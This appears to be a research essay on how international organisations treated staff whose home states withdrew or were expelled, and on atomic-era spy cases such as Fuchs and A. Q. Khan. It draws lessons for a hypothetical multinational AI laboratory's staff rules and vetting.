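The OPCW's Director-General challenged the early termination of his appointment at the ILO Administrative Tribunal. The OPCW replied that its member states had taken a political decision, which no employment tribunal could review, and that the Director-General was not a staff member. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003). It held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, whatever the politics behind it and however senior the body that takes it.

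The judges held that if member states could remove the head of an organisation whenever they liked, its officials would be open to pressure and political change. They did not rule out dismissal for grave misconduct, but in that case Bustani would have been entitled to defend himself effectively before an independent and impartial body. He had no such hearing. In their formal decision, the member states cited only a lack of confidence in him.

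The judges set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani the pay he would have earned until May 2005, less any sums the OPCW had paid him on leaving. They added 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 for costs. He had asked for a million euros for moral injury and intended to give the money to the OPCW's programme of assistance to developing countries.

According to the abstract of *Casenote*, an article on the judgment, the ruling can be read as taking the law in a new direction, because the tribunal purported to set aside a decision of the organisation's full membership. The article also notes that the head of an organisation is more than an ordinary employee. That difference should help the engineer in the example, who has no political role, because the other members would find it harder to argue that they must have confidence in him personally.

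Timing explains much of why Bustani won and Yakimetz lost. Bustani had three years of his term left, so the OPCW needed a valid ground and a fair procedure to remove him. The United Nations waited for Yakimetz's contract to expire and then had only to show that it had considered him for a further appointment. If the forty citizens in the example had five-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, about eight contracts would expire each year, and the laboratory's management could remove all forty in five years without dismissing anybody. But refusing every renewal on the same ground would be evidence that management was following a policy the other members wanted and had not considered individuals at all.

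### Losing the case and keeping the person out

An official who wins may receive compensation instead of returning to work. In 1953, UN Secretary-General Hammarskjöld paid four dismissed Americans rather than reinstate them. The statute of the present UN Dispute Tribunal, which began work in 2009, still allows this. When its judges cancel a decision on an appointment or a dismissal, they must also set a sum that the organisation may pay instead of complying. Compensation is normally limited to two years' net base salary. The ILO's tribunal can order reinstatement, which Bustani did not request, but it may award money instead where it thinks reinstatement impossible or unwise.

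The United Nations Juridical Yearbook's *Decisions of administrative tribunals of the United Nations and related intergovernmental organizations* (1989) lists the case of Shankar, who challenged a decision to compensate him rather than reinstate him after a separation flawed by bad faith and a lack of due process.

There are reasons for the arrangement. Even Jennings agreed that judges could not take over the Secretary-General's power to appoint staff, and an organisation cannot easily work with someone it no longer trusts. But the arrangement lets an organisation exclude staff unlawfully if it pays them compensation, and for an AI laboratory the sum would be small. If forty engineers each earned 150,000 dollars a year, two years' pay for all of them would come to 12 million dollars. A management that feared losing its best model to a hostile state would probably pay that readily. The threat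 of litigation is therefore a weak restraint on such an employer, though people who have done nothing wrong would at least receive some money while they look for other work.

### When the other members object and the evidence is secret

Suppose the four remaining members tell the laboratory's director that the engineer is a security risk. The director may listen to them, but under Rosescu he may not decide against the laboratory's own interests to satisfy them. In the Yakimetz case, the Secretary-General's lawyers rightly pointed out that a decision can please a government without having been dictated by it. Member states had pressed him in opposite directions, so any decision would have suited one of them.

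A better test is whether the director would have made the same decision on the evidence if no government had expressed a preference. If a government reports that the engineer has met an intelligence officer from his home country, the laboratory can check that information and ask him to respond to it. But governments that demand he leave because of his nationality are giving an instruction, even if all four do so politely and call it advice.

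Secret intelligence falls between the two, because a government may refuse to show it to the director for fear of endangering a source. Bustani's right to defend himself effectively would mean little if he could not learn what he was accused of. But the judges described that right in connection with dismissal for misconduct, and an engineer commits no misconduct by being vulnerable because his mother lives in the capital of a hostile state. A laboratory could argue that moving him to less sensitive work is a precaution that requires no hearing.

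None of these four rulings answers that argument, because none was based on a finding that the official was a security risk. The Yakimetz case comes closest because it involved an unexplained ban. Jennings concluded that there must have been reasons for the ban that the Court could not know, and that the Secretary-General might have needed to consider them in later decisions. Jennings would not take the Secretary-General's word that Yakimetz had been considered for a post, but he let the reasons for the ban remain undisclosed. Since even the strictest judge in the case accepted that secrecy, a tribunal would probably give a laboratory with real secrets considerable latitude over access, but less over dismissal.

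The laboratory's founders could settle more of this in advance. The OPCW handles confidential information about chemical plants, and its staff regulations already require that appeals to the ILO's tribunal respect its confidentiality policy. An AI laboratory could go further and let the judges examine secret evidence in a closed session, with a security-cleared lawyer to challenge it on the engineer's behalf. Abolishing hearings through the staff rules would be risky. According to a report written for the Administrative Tribunal of the Council of Europe, general principles of law rank above an organisation's internal rules, so judges could refuse to apply a rule that denied staff a fair hearing. A national security exception would be more likely to survive in the founding treaty, which every member would have to accept before knowing whose citizens the exception would affect.

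## Jobs, promotion and residence when a home state leaves

Few officials take their employers to a tribunal. When a state leaves, the treatment of its other citizens on the staff depends mostly on a few lines in the staff rules and on how management chooses to apply them. Organisations have had to make that choice since the 1930s, when three great powers left the League of Nations and some of their citizens stayed on at its Secretariat in Geneva.

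### Germans, Japanese and Italians at the League

Japan and Germany announced in 1933 that they were leaving the League, and Italy followed in December 1937. Two months later Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, told Parliament that a League staff list of October 1937 contained 11 Germans, three Japanese and 31 Italians, according to Hansard (1938), the official record of debates. So the League still employed Germans and Japanese four years after their governments had given notice. A junior minister had said in December that only "one or two Germans and a Japanese" remained (Hansard, 1937), but he could not give exact numbers and may have been thinking of senior officials.

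The Italian officials had more to fear from their own government than from the League. The government summoned them to the Italian consulate and asked them to resign. Nelson Evening Mail's *Italian League Officials* (1937) reported a promise of no pressure, along with a hint that anyone who stayed "would have to take the consequences". By February ten had resigned and 21 apparently had not.

An MP asked Eden whether he would seek the resignation of the Germans and Italians who remained in the League Secretariat. Eden replied that this was not a matter for him and that members of the Secretariat did not represent their governments. The second point was less true of the under-secretaries-general, whom Ikonomou, a historian at the University of Copenhagen, describes as holding essentially "ambassadorial positions". Their presence showed that the League was on normal terms with their countries,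 so these posts lost their purpose once those countries left. A joint laboratory that promised each member a deputy director would have the same difficulty if a member left.

### British staff in the European Union

Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 and left in January 2020. At the start of 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, employed 899 of about 2,000 British staff, according to Agence Europe.

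Unlike the UN Charter, the EU's Staff Regulations require officials to be nationals of a member state. If an official loses that nationality, Article 49 allows but does not oblige the appointing authority, which hires and dismisses staff, to require them to resign. In January 2018 Günther Oettinger, the commissioner responsible for staff, said he would propose that the Commission not use this power on British officials after Brexit. According to the staff union U4U (2018), he stressed that the British were loyal European officials whom the Commission wanted to count on in future.

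The Commission adopted the proposal on 28 March 2018. It promised not to use Article 49 against British officials except in specific, justified cases, such as conflicts of interest or international obligations. USF, a federation of staff unions, published the text as *the British nationality after Brexit*. The exceptions were narrow in Brussels. An official who negotiated with Britain would have an obvious conflict, and someone working on secret technology might too, since Brexit also shut Britain out of the secure service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. At an AI laboratory, the same exceptions might cover most of the technical staff.

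The other institutions could set their own policies. The Council of the EU, where member governments meet, left the status of its British officials unchanged, as Agence Europe's *What future in store for British EU officials* reported.

Temporary and contract staff were in a weaker position than permanent British officials, because they needed an exception to stay, while the officials would stay unless an exception applied. The Commission said the law obliged it to examine these cases one by one. It promised to be generous and transparent, but it would judge each case by the interests of the service, so a person's usefulness counted for more than their loyalty. A legal study for the European Parliament (2017) also examined less conspicuous ways to remove permanent officials, such as early retirement or compulsory leave "in the interests of the service".

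The Commission ultimately removed few people. The staff union U4U later wrote that most British staff, both officials and temporary employees, had stayed. The union had campaigned for this outcome and was pleased with it, but it would also have had good reason to complain if the Commission had broken its promise.

Britain left Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community, when it left the EU. Fusion for Energy, the EU body in Barcelona that supplies Europe's share of ITER, applies the EU's staff rules, and bodies of this kind rely heavily on temporary and contract staff. British fusion engineers there would therefore have needed an exception, unlike British career officials in Brussels. A joint AI laboratory would probably hire its engineers on similar terms.

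British experts on loan from their government received no such assurance. In July 2018 Selmayr and Schmid (2018), the senior officials of the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service, told British staff that all British seconded national experts in the diplomatic service, including military experts, would have to leave by 29 March 2019, the date then planned for Brexit. This applied both at headquarters and in the EU's missions abroad. They were ending loans, as the Pentagon did with the Turkish officers, but gave eight months' notice instead of eight weeks.

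British staff who kept their jobs in EU institutions could still have trouble getting promoted. One British employee of the European Parliament told Prospect that colleagues had already discouraged them from seeking promotion. Senior posts often require support from a candidate's own government, and Britain no longer had any influence. According to a Reuters report in the Daily Times (2018), managers had passed over some Britons for promotions they expected, or had taken them off work that might divide their loyalties between Brussels and London. Some took offence because the referendum had, if anything, strengthened their commitment to the EU. A Commission spokeswoman said that promotion depended only on merit.

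These accounts come from unnamed officials, and neither report gives promotion figures by nationality, so they cannot show how common the problem was. They are still plausible, because a manager can quietly prefer another candidate without breaking any promise about dismissal.

Brexit put British EU staff's pensions at less risk than their promotions. *How will Brexit affect the social security rights*, an analysis published by the London School of Economics, predicted little change for these staff, at least during the transition period, because their rights came from EU staff rules, not national law.

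### Russian staff at the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, expelled Russia on 16 March 2022. Russia's diplomats flew home in July, according to Agence Europe's *Members of Russian Permanent Representation to Council of Europe leave Strasbourg*, but Russians on the organisation's own staff did not have to leave. In September, 98 employees still held Russian citizenship, and about two-thirds of them had a second citizenship, according to the Committee of Ministers' *Termination of contracts of citizens of the Russian Federation* (2022). Twelve held the grade of head of division or higher.

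Marija Pejčinović Burić, the Secretary General, had announced in April that Russian staff with permanent contracts could stay. She would consider renewing the fixed-term contracts of those who were also citizens of a member state. But the 31 people on fixed-term contracts who were citizens of Russia alone would have to leave when their contracts expired. Seventeen of them worked in the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, which prepares cases for the judges.

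Four assistant lawyers in the registry challenged this rule before the Council of Europe Administrative Tribunal in *Olga Orekhova and Others v. Secretary General of the Council of Europe*. They had passed a two-year probation, and their director wrote that in normal circumstances he would have recommended them without hesitation for the usual two further years. They argued that the nationality condition applied only at recruitment, when Russia was still a member. In April 2023 the judges held that one purpose of a fixed-term contract is to let the employer check on expiry whether the person still meets the conditions. Since nationality is a matter of fact, the Secretary General had no discretion to make an exception.

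Natalia Zaytseva, a human rights lawyer, first came to Strasbourg in 2011 on loan from the Russian government. A security officer might have asked about that, and might have been reassured that by 2022 she had outstanding appraisals and a post unconnected with Russia. The Council of Europe Administrative Tribunal's *Natalia Zaytseva v. Secretary General of the Council of Europe* shows that none of this made any difference, because the rule was based only on citizenship and she was solely a Russian citizen when her contract ended.

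A second passport made renewal possible but did not guarantee it. In a ruling published by the Council of Europe, the judges rejected the claim of a French-Russian assistant lawyer whose contract had also lapsed. The organisation said the registry needed fewer lawyers for Russian cases because the number coming in had fallen by more than half. It gave the same reason to a colleague who had acquired a member state's nationality before his contract ended.

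UNESCO lost Duberg's case in 1955 because the judges rejected its reason for not renewing his contract. The Council of Europe won because its reason was written into the staff rules. The judges in the second case noted that NATO, the OECD and the EU have similar nationality conditions. If a joint laboratory copied one of these conditions without allowing exceptions, it would have to let the engineer go when his contract expired, even if his colleagues and the other members wanted to keep him. If it used the UN Charter's wording instead, it could decide whether to keep him.

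Pollez reported in *Council of Europe under scrutiny over remaining Russian staffers* (AFP, May 2023) that permanent staff kept their jobs because dismissing them would have exposed the organisation to lawsuits. Junior lawyers left while long-serving senior staff, who probably knew more, stayed, which is the opposite of what a security officer would want.

Several governments objected. Latvia called the situation "intolerable", and an unnamed diplomat told AFP that the Russians still had access to documents and discussions. Neither described a leak. AFP's sources said that just over 40 Russians remained, down from 90 at the start of 2023. Lapsed contracts may not account for the whole fall. Some of the Russians had become French citizens, and several sources said that the organisation could resolve the problem by counting them in France's quota.

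### Sensitive jobs instead of suspect people

In March 2023 the member governments asked Pejčinović Burić to deal with the risk of outsiders putting pressure on staff in sensitive posts. Her administration assessed the jobs rather than the people who held them, considering each job's management and financial responsibilities, its political visibility, the importance of its decisions and its access to confidential information.

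It then moved three division heads, all with Russian and French nationality, who had run legal support, political advice and internal audit. Two went to the directorate for the quality of medicines and one to a division for culture and heritage. They kept their grade and pay but did more junior jobs. One returned to a post at his own grade in January 2024.

In the Council of Europe Administrative Tribunal's *E.T. and Others v. Secretary General of the Council of Europe* (2024), the three complainants objected that nobody had assessed them individually. The Secretary General replied that individual assessments would contradict her position that their loyalty was not in doubt, and would require an unjustified investigation of their private lives. The assessments would also not have changed how outsiders saw them. She acknowledged that the concerns she had received about the three were unsubstantiated,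 but argued that the mere perception of a risk could damage the organisation.

The judges upheld the transfers in March 2024. They accepted that Russian citizenship had been fundamental to the decisions, but found the treatment proportionate because the three had kept their pay and the transfers were temporary. They also noted that other Russian managers had kept their posts, and described the process as a careful case-by-case analysis. That description is hard to reconcile with the Secretary General's argument against examining individuals.

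The Secretary General told the judges that the transfers were partly meant to get the member states to accept her decision to keep Russians on the staff. She probably would not have moved the three if no government had complained. The Staff Committee called the arrangement a compromise with states that wanted harsher measures. It was probably good for most of the Russian staff, but three people lost their posts because of suspicions that their employer did not share.

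An AI laboratory could use the first half of this method by listing, before any member leaves, the posts that give access to model weights or security systems. To decide who should leave those posts, the laboratory would also need evidence about the people in them. The Council of Europe had little such evidence, although AFP reported that one Russian transferred from an anti-money-laundering unit was the son of a reported secret service general.

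The next expulsion could be harsher for staff, because the Council of Europe has since amended its rules so that the Secretary General may dismiss even permanent staff when their state stops being a member.

### American staff and the loss of American money

The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026, a year after President Trump announced it. AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reported that Washington had withdrawn all its personnel working with WHO. This presumably means government employees, not WHO's own staff. WHO's constitution, like the UN Charter, does not make a staff member's job depend on their country's membership.

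The withdrawal affected WHO's own staff mainly through the budget. In March 2025 the organisation limited staff contracts to one year, according to The Standard's *WHO starts process of slimming down in response to US cuts*. Devex's *WHO to lose nearly 2,400 jobs by mid-2026* reported that WHO had 9,401 employees in January 2025 and expected to lose 2,371 of them by June 2026. Of these, 1,089 were leaving through natural attrition and 1,282 were losing their jobs. Attrition seemed to include unrenewed short-term contracts, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO cutting up to 28% of staff by June 2026*. The published figures break the cuts down by region, not by citizenship.

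People from states that had stayed in WHO lost their jobs because another state had left. Argentina was leaving too, according to Bloomberg Government's *WHO to Cut Jobs Amid ‘Significant’ Funding Constraints* (2026), and the United States gave notice in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. If the five members of the joint laboratory paid equal shares, it would lose a fifth of its budget when one left. Management would then have a lawful reason to abolish posts, and it could easily choose those of people it already wanted to lose. A reserve fund that covered salaries for a year or two would make it harder to use the budget loss as an excuse.

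### How the groups compare

| Staff | How their state left | Contract | What they kept | What they lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italians at the League | Withdrawal | League officials | Their posts, if they stayed | At least ten resigned after their government asked them to |
| Britons at the European Commission | Negotiated withdrawal | Permanent | Job and pension rights | Some reported losing promotions or sensitive work |
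| Britons at the European Commission | Negotiated withdrawal | Temporary or contract | In most cases, the job | Any assurance of staying without an individual exception |
| Britons in the EU's diplomatic service | Negotiated withdrawal | On loan from Britain | Nothing beyond the notice period | Their posts |
| Russians at the Council of Europe | Expulsion | Permanent | Job and pay | Some managers lost their posts |
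| Russians with a second, member-state citizenship | Expulsion | Fixed-term | The possibility of renewal | Some lost their jobs as the work declined |
| Russians with no other citizenship | Expulsion | Fixed-term | Job until the contract expired | Renewal, and with it the right to live in France |
| Americans at WHO | Withdrawal | WHO employees | No reported cuts by nationality | Security, along with everyone else |

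The type of contract is a better predictor of whether staff keep their jobs than how hostile the departure was. Permanent staff kept their jobs even after Russia was expelled, while experts on loan from Britain had to leave even though Britain was a friendly state and had negotiated its exit.

But most of these employers had few secrets, and neither Britain nor the United States became an enemy of the organisation it had left, so being generous to staff carried little risk. The registry in Strasbourg is a partial exception, because its files identify people who have brought complaints against Russia, and a leak could have put them in danger. The stated reason for letting the four lawyers go was still eligibility, not security. These cases show that an organisation can keep a departed member's citizens on its staff for years, but they don't show that a laboratory with valuable models could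 do so safely.

### The right to stay in the country

An official's residence permit usually depends on a headquarters agreement, the treaty in which the host state sets out the privileges of the organisation and its staff. A foreign employee may live in the host country for years on a permit that is valid only while the job lasts. The Russian users at CERN lost their visas when their contracts ended, as did some of the Russians in Strasbourg.

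Zaytseva learned on 12 May 2022 that the organisation would not renew her contract, which ended on 31 May. She received two months' pay in place of notice and had to return her residence permit within a month of leaving. She therefore had about seven weeks between learning of the decision and losing the permit, although the general policy had been public since 20 April. The Secretary General pointed out that she had not asked for more time.

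She was raising two children alone in France while her partner lived abroad. She had asked for unpaid leave until September 2024, which would have kept her on the staff while she married him and gained the nationality of another member state. The organisation refused because leave cannot outlast a contract, and the judges agreed.

Another Russian had worked at the registry since 2014. In the Council of Europe Administrative Tribunal's *I. S. v. Secretary General of the Council of Europe* (2024), this person described losing their only income, their right to a pension, their French residence permit and the chance of French citizenship, which they had applied for in 2022. They could not get a private-sector job without a work permit, and other international organisations would not hire them because of their nationality. They feared prosecution if they returned to Russia, partly because of their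 work in Strasbourg.

The Secretary General answered that the right to remain in France was a matter for the French authorities, and that the employee had not shown that a return to Russia was imminent or likely. The judges held that the other losses were "the inevitable effects of the loss of his/her job". The duty to look after staff did not oblige the organisation to offer a contract, and the employee had not said what other protection they wanted.

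That ruling is understandable as employment law, but staff who lose their jobs also lose the host state's residence permit, and nobody is responsible for that consequence, which is the most dangerous one. Britons in the EU were better protected because Britain's withdrawal treaty let those already living in a member state stay. An expelled state is unlikely to negotiate anything similar for its citizens.

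A joint laboratory's headquarters agreement could fill the gap by requiring the host to let staff from a departed member stay with their families for at least a year after their jobs end, and to let those staff work for another employer. The host could also promise not to send anyone back while their asylum claim is pending. It would still want the power to remove anyone it had evidence against, but the agreement could require it to decide each case individually.

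## Spy cases in joint and multinational programmes

None of the exclusions described so far followed a proven leak by the people excluded. The best evidence of how staff leak from joint projects comes from spy cases, especially those in atomic programmes. We can learn from these cases how individual leaks happened, but not how common leaks are.

### Klaus Fuchs and the reviews that cleared him

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb while working on the joint British and American atomic project. He had joined the Communist Party in Germany and campaigned against the Nazis before fleeing to Britain in 1933. The next year the German consul in Bristol told the local chief constable about Fuchs's party work. The information came from the Gestapo, so British officials suspected bias and disregarded it. Prime Minister Clement Attlee later said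 that officials had looked into the report and found no support for it. But Reynolds (2003), in *How atom spy slipped security net*, found no sign in the files of MI5, Britain's security service, that anyone had looked into it.

Britain interned Klaus Fuchs as an enemy alien in 1940 and then released him. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, recruited him for secret atomic research at Birmingham University. MI5 asked the city's chief constable whether Fuchs's politics or associates had attracted attention. He replied that they had not, that Peierls vouched for Fuchs, and that Fuchs professed only a "passive" interest in politics. MI5 still had concerns, according to *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), but Fuchs got his clearance, and in 1942 he became a British subject.

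By the end of 1942 Klaus Fuchs was a Soviet source. Reynolds dates Fuchs's first contact with the Soviet embassy to 1941 or earlier, while *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, from Britain's National Archives, gives 1942 as the year he volunteered.

MI5 reviewed Fuchs's case several times. In 1943 one of its officers, Daphne Bosanquet, had an informant's report and the results of a two-week check on his mail. She concluded that he had done his job for some years without apparent trouble and could safely continue. A colleague, d'Arcy Hughes, objected that a clever man in his position would avoid trouble and might still be passing on secrets. Reynolds thinks MI5 used the wrong test. Its officers kept asking whether Fuchs was politically active in Britain and were reassured when they found no sign of it, although a spy would have good reason to stay out of politics.

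In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, under which the two countries pooled their atomic scientists (CNN, 2019). Fuchs went to the United States with the British mission that winter. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, accepted Britain's assurance that British security had cleared every member of the mission. Major Garrett of MI5 thought Fuchs would be "rather safer in America", where he would find it hard to meet communists. In 1944 he advised against mentioning Fuchs's "proclivities" to the American authorities.

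The Americans received Britain's conclusion about Klaus Fuchs without the doubts behind it. The habit of accepting a partner's clearance continued after the war. In October 1947 a British official in Washington asked the US Atomic Energy Commission to clear Fuchs for another visit, and the Commission did so 16 days later. Any project that accepts its members' clearances runs the same risk, as NATO found decades later with Herman Simm, an Estonian official who spied for Russia.

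### What he passed and how MI5 found him

In New York, Fuchs gave Harry Gold, an American courier for Soviet intelligence, details of the process for enriching uranium. In 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave Gold a description of the plutonium bomb. After the war he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, where he passed on early ideas for the hydrogen bomb.

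Historians commonly estimate that he saved the Soviet atomic programme one to two years, though some are reluctant to give a figure. The programme's pace also depended heavily on its uranium supply. Its chief, Lavrenty Beria, used stolen information partly to check his own scientists' work, so they may have repeated much of the stolen research anyway.

MI5 had another chance to catch Fuchs after the war. In 1946 one of its officers, Michael Serpell, warned that Fuchs's political quietness did not reduce the danger. Henry Arnold, Harwell's security officer, had doubts too, and MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947. It found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. Security officials then discovered communist connections among junior staff, and by May 1948 Harwell had dismissed three of them, while Fuchs kept his post.

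Evidence from outside the vetting system exposed Fuchs. American codebreakers in the VENONA programme found from Soviet wartime telegrams that a member of the British mission had passed on documents in 1944. In 1949 MI5 narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls and tapped both men's telephones. Fuchs gave MI5 a pretext to interview him when he told Arnold that his own father was taking a post in East Germany. He confessed in January 1950.

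The trial on 1 March lasted an hour and a half. Fuchs pleaded guilty to four charges of communicating information to a potential enemy, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. According to the National Archives in London, the conviction rested entirely on his confession, because investigators had found no evidence of their own. Britain also stripped him of his British nationality.

The arrest sent shock waves through Anglo-American relations, as British government historians put it in *What's the Context?* (2020). A 1946 American law had already ended most atomic cooperation, and the two governments were negotiating to restore it when the news broke. The talks failed, and full cooperation did not resume until 1958. One spy therefore deprived Britain of years of access to American research, in addition to whatever he gave the Soviet Union.

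### Which rule would have stopped him

A ban on citizens of the adversary would have missed Fuchs. He was a British subject who had never held Soviet citizenship, and the Soviet Union was an ally when he began spying for it. A rule based on affiliation would also have missed him, because his employers were British.

After Fuchs's arrest, John Bricker, a Republican senator, said that he had always opposed using foreign scientists on atomic projects. A ban on everyone born in Germany would have kept Fuchs out, but it would also have excluded Peierls. In 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch, a refugee from Austria, had shown that a bomb was feasible, and their work started the British project.

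Individual assessment had the best chance of stopping Fuchs. The police had the consul's report seven years before he started secret work, and an investigator who took it seriously could have confirmed it. The difficulty was deciding what to do about it. Kassimeris and Price note that Britain cleared a significant number of scientists with similar politics because winning the war mattered more. If MI5 had refused them all, it would have stopped Fuchs but also excluded many people who are not known to have leaked anything.

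The usual warning signs were poor at distinguishing Peierls from Fuchs. Peierls had a Russian wife and had visited the Soviet Union in 1937, whereas Fuchs had no Soviet relatives. An official judging them by foreign family ties would have thought Peierls the greater risk. MI5 opened his post in 1947, investigated him again in 1949 and found nothing against him.

No nationality test would have excluded the other well-known atomic spies of the period. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, joined Los Alamos at 18 and approached Soviet intelligence within a year because he feared the consequences of an American monopoly on the bomb. David Greenglass, an American soldier who worked there as a machinist, passed on sketches of parts for the plutonium bomb after his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him. Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, who led it to Greenglass.

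Alan Nunn May was a British-born communist who worked on the joint project's Canadian branch. BBC News, in *Mystery over UK atomic spy solved*, reported from MI5's files that Engelbert Broda, an Austrian communist and fellow scientist, recruited him in 1942 when both worked at a Cambridge laboratory. A Soviet defector in Canada exposed Nunn May in 1945. MI5 let him return to London, hoping he would lead it to other agents, but he never did, according to The Independent. He confessed in February 1946 and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

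### What happened to Fuchs's colleagues

After the arrest, British officials designed a stricter system called positive vetting, in which investigators look into a person's reliability instead of only searching files for adverse information. They initially planned to apply it to about 1,000 posts. Part of their aim was to convince Washington that Britain took security seriously.

Harwell's staff suffered most from the change of mood. Brian Flowers, who later took over Fuchs's post, called the affair a "dreadful morale breaker". Managers moved some members of Fuchs's division to administrative jobs, and others left for good. MI5 kept a file on Fuchs's former boss, Herbert Skinner, and Skinner's wife, Erna, until at least 1953, though it had found nothing incriminating.

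Boris Davison was in a similar position to the engineer in the five-state example, whose mother lives in the capital of the member that left. Davison was born in Russia to a British father and a Russian mother, and took over many of Fuchs's hardest calculations. Time reported in *Great Britain* that Harwell cleared him twice although his mother still lived in the Soviet Union. He is not known to have leaked anything, but Kassimeris and Price name him among the scientists whose careers the affair damaged.

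Bruno Pontecorvo's case is the strongest evidence that removing a doubtful employee does not necessarily end the danger. Pontecorvo, an Italian who had become British in 1948, told Arnold in March 1950 that his brother was a communist. In April he falsely denied being one himself, but he and Arnold came to accept that he should leave Harwell, and a university post in Liverpool was ready for him. He went on holiday that summer and defected to the Soviet Union. The FBI had found communist pamphlets at his home in Oklahoma in 1942, but because of administrative errors MI5 did not hear of this until July 1950.

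Pontecorvo later blamed his departure on witch-hunts and pressure from the security services during vetting. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he may have feared exposure instead. But nobody has found evidence that he passed on secrets before he left. If his account is even partly true, the attempt to move him away from secrets helped push a first-rate physicist to join the adversary. A laboratory that takes away someone's access should therefore offer them other work they might want, rather than leave them resentful and free to travel for months.

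### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch subcontractor

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded URENCO in 1970 to enrich uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in the Dutch Stork group that worked for URENCO's Dutch partner, UCN. He never worked for URENCO directly, but three years later he went home with knowledge that helped Pakistan build its bomb.

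Khan got in after only a simple check of records, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), a report by the intelligence committee of the Dutch lower house. The Dutch security service, the BVD, checked no further because the economics ministry had rated his job as requiring little confidentiality, and it found nothing against him. Shepherd (1979), in *Pages 6-7 from FCO 96952*, a confidential letter in British files, passes on a complaint that Khan received his clearance partly because he had said he intended to become Dutch, though he never applied for citizenship.

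The check suited Khan's job on paper, but in autumn 1974 he spent two weeks translating documents at UCN's enrichment plant in Almelo, and the government seems to have learned of this only later. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and by most accounts Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister within months. Pakistan and the Netherlands had not fallen out, so a security officer watching for a political break between them would have had no reason to look at Khan again.

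Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer and a colleague of Khan's, said that Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. According to the Dutch interior ministry's investigation, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. He rang again when nothing happened. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name.

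In 1976 Veerman mentioned his suspicions to his manager during a car journey, but only vaguely, because he knew that the manager got on well with Khan. He set them out in detail that September, about nine months after Khan had left, at a meeting with the company's directors and a BVD official.

Official accounts disagree about how early FDO knew. A government working group concluded in 1979 that Veerman first raised the alarm in September 1976, and his own versions varied over the years, but the interior ministry accepted that the anonymous calls of 1975 took place. In 1977 Khan wrote to Veerman from Pakistan asking for photographs of secret material. Veerman told the BVD that a superior had advised him to burn the letter because it could harm the company if the police got hold of it. FDO applied to dismiss him in October 1977, officially for lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978.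 Decades later, the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found that his reports had probably contributed to his dismissal.

The authorities also had suspicions by 1975, when they learned of Khan's unusual interest in parts of the centrifuge project. His employer took him off that work at the request of a security official from the economics ministry. The BVD investigated again but could not show that he had obtained vital information. Soon afterwards he left for Pakistan on holiday and stayed there.

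Justice minister Piet Hein Donner defended this record in a Tweede Kamer debate in January 2006, arguing that prosecutors could not bring a case on suspicion alone. He was right about that, but the government could have told its partners without prosecuting anyone. Tam Dalyell, a British MP, asked why the Dutch had said nothing to Britain and West Germany for four years (Hansard, 1979). The three governments' joint committee did not agree to review security until June 1979, the home secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1979).

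The Dutch sent their inquiry's findings to parliament on 29 February 1980, according to Hansard (1980). According to the published version, quoted by Kernenergie in Nederland in *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, there was no conclusive proof that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on, but it was plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel says that a secret version from July 1979 recorded his access to a newer centrifuge, the 4-M. The government released the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005) only after 26 years, with names removed.

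It is still unclear what Khan took. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economics minister in 2006, thought he had probably taken knowledge of URENCO's suppliers rather than blueprints. Another member objected that blueprints inspectors had since found in Iran reportedly matched ones Khan took from the Netherlands. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, as Boer, van der Keur and colleagues (2004) describe in *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology*. An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had gone to the wrong address.

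A nationality rule would have stopped Khan only if it excluded everyone from outside the three partner countries. Pakistan was not a partner, and few people in 1972 would have listed it as an adversary. Brinkhorst still opposed such rules in 2006. He said that the Dutch did not turn people away merely for coming from a particular country, and that they needed many skilled workers from India, which, like Pakistan, had nuclear weapons outside the non-proliferation treaty. Rechecking employees whenever their work became more sensitive would have been far less of a burden than a ban, as would giving Veerman a way to report a colleague without going through that colleague's friends.

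### Soviet officials at the United Nations

Unlike Fuchs and Khan, who decided for themselves to help another country, many of the Soviet citizens in the UN Secretariat were placed there by their government. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985) counted 773 Soviet staff across the UN system, 69 of them at the IAEA. It estimated that about a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers and said that all the Soviets there had to answer requests from the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service.

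The report describes how Moscow kept control of Soviet staff at the UN, all of whom had sworn the oath of independence. Their government nominated them for their jobs, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them, and they came on secondment rather than applying themselves. They handed their whole UN salary to a clerk at the Soviet mission, who gave them back a diplomat's pay plus 10 per cent. They had to report every contact with a foreigner, and the mission wrote its own assessment of their work.

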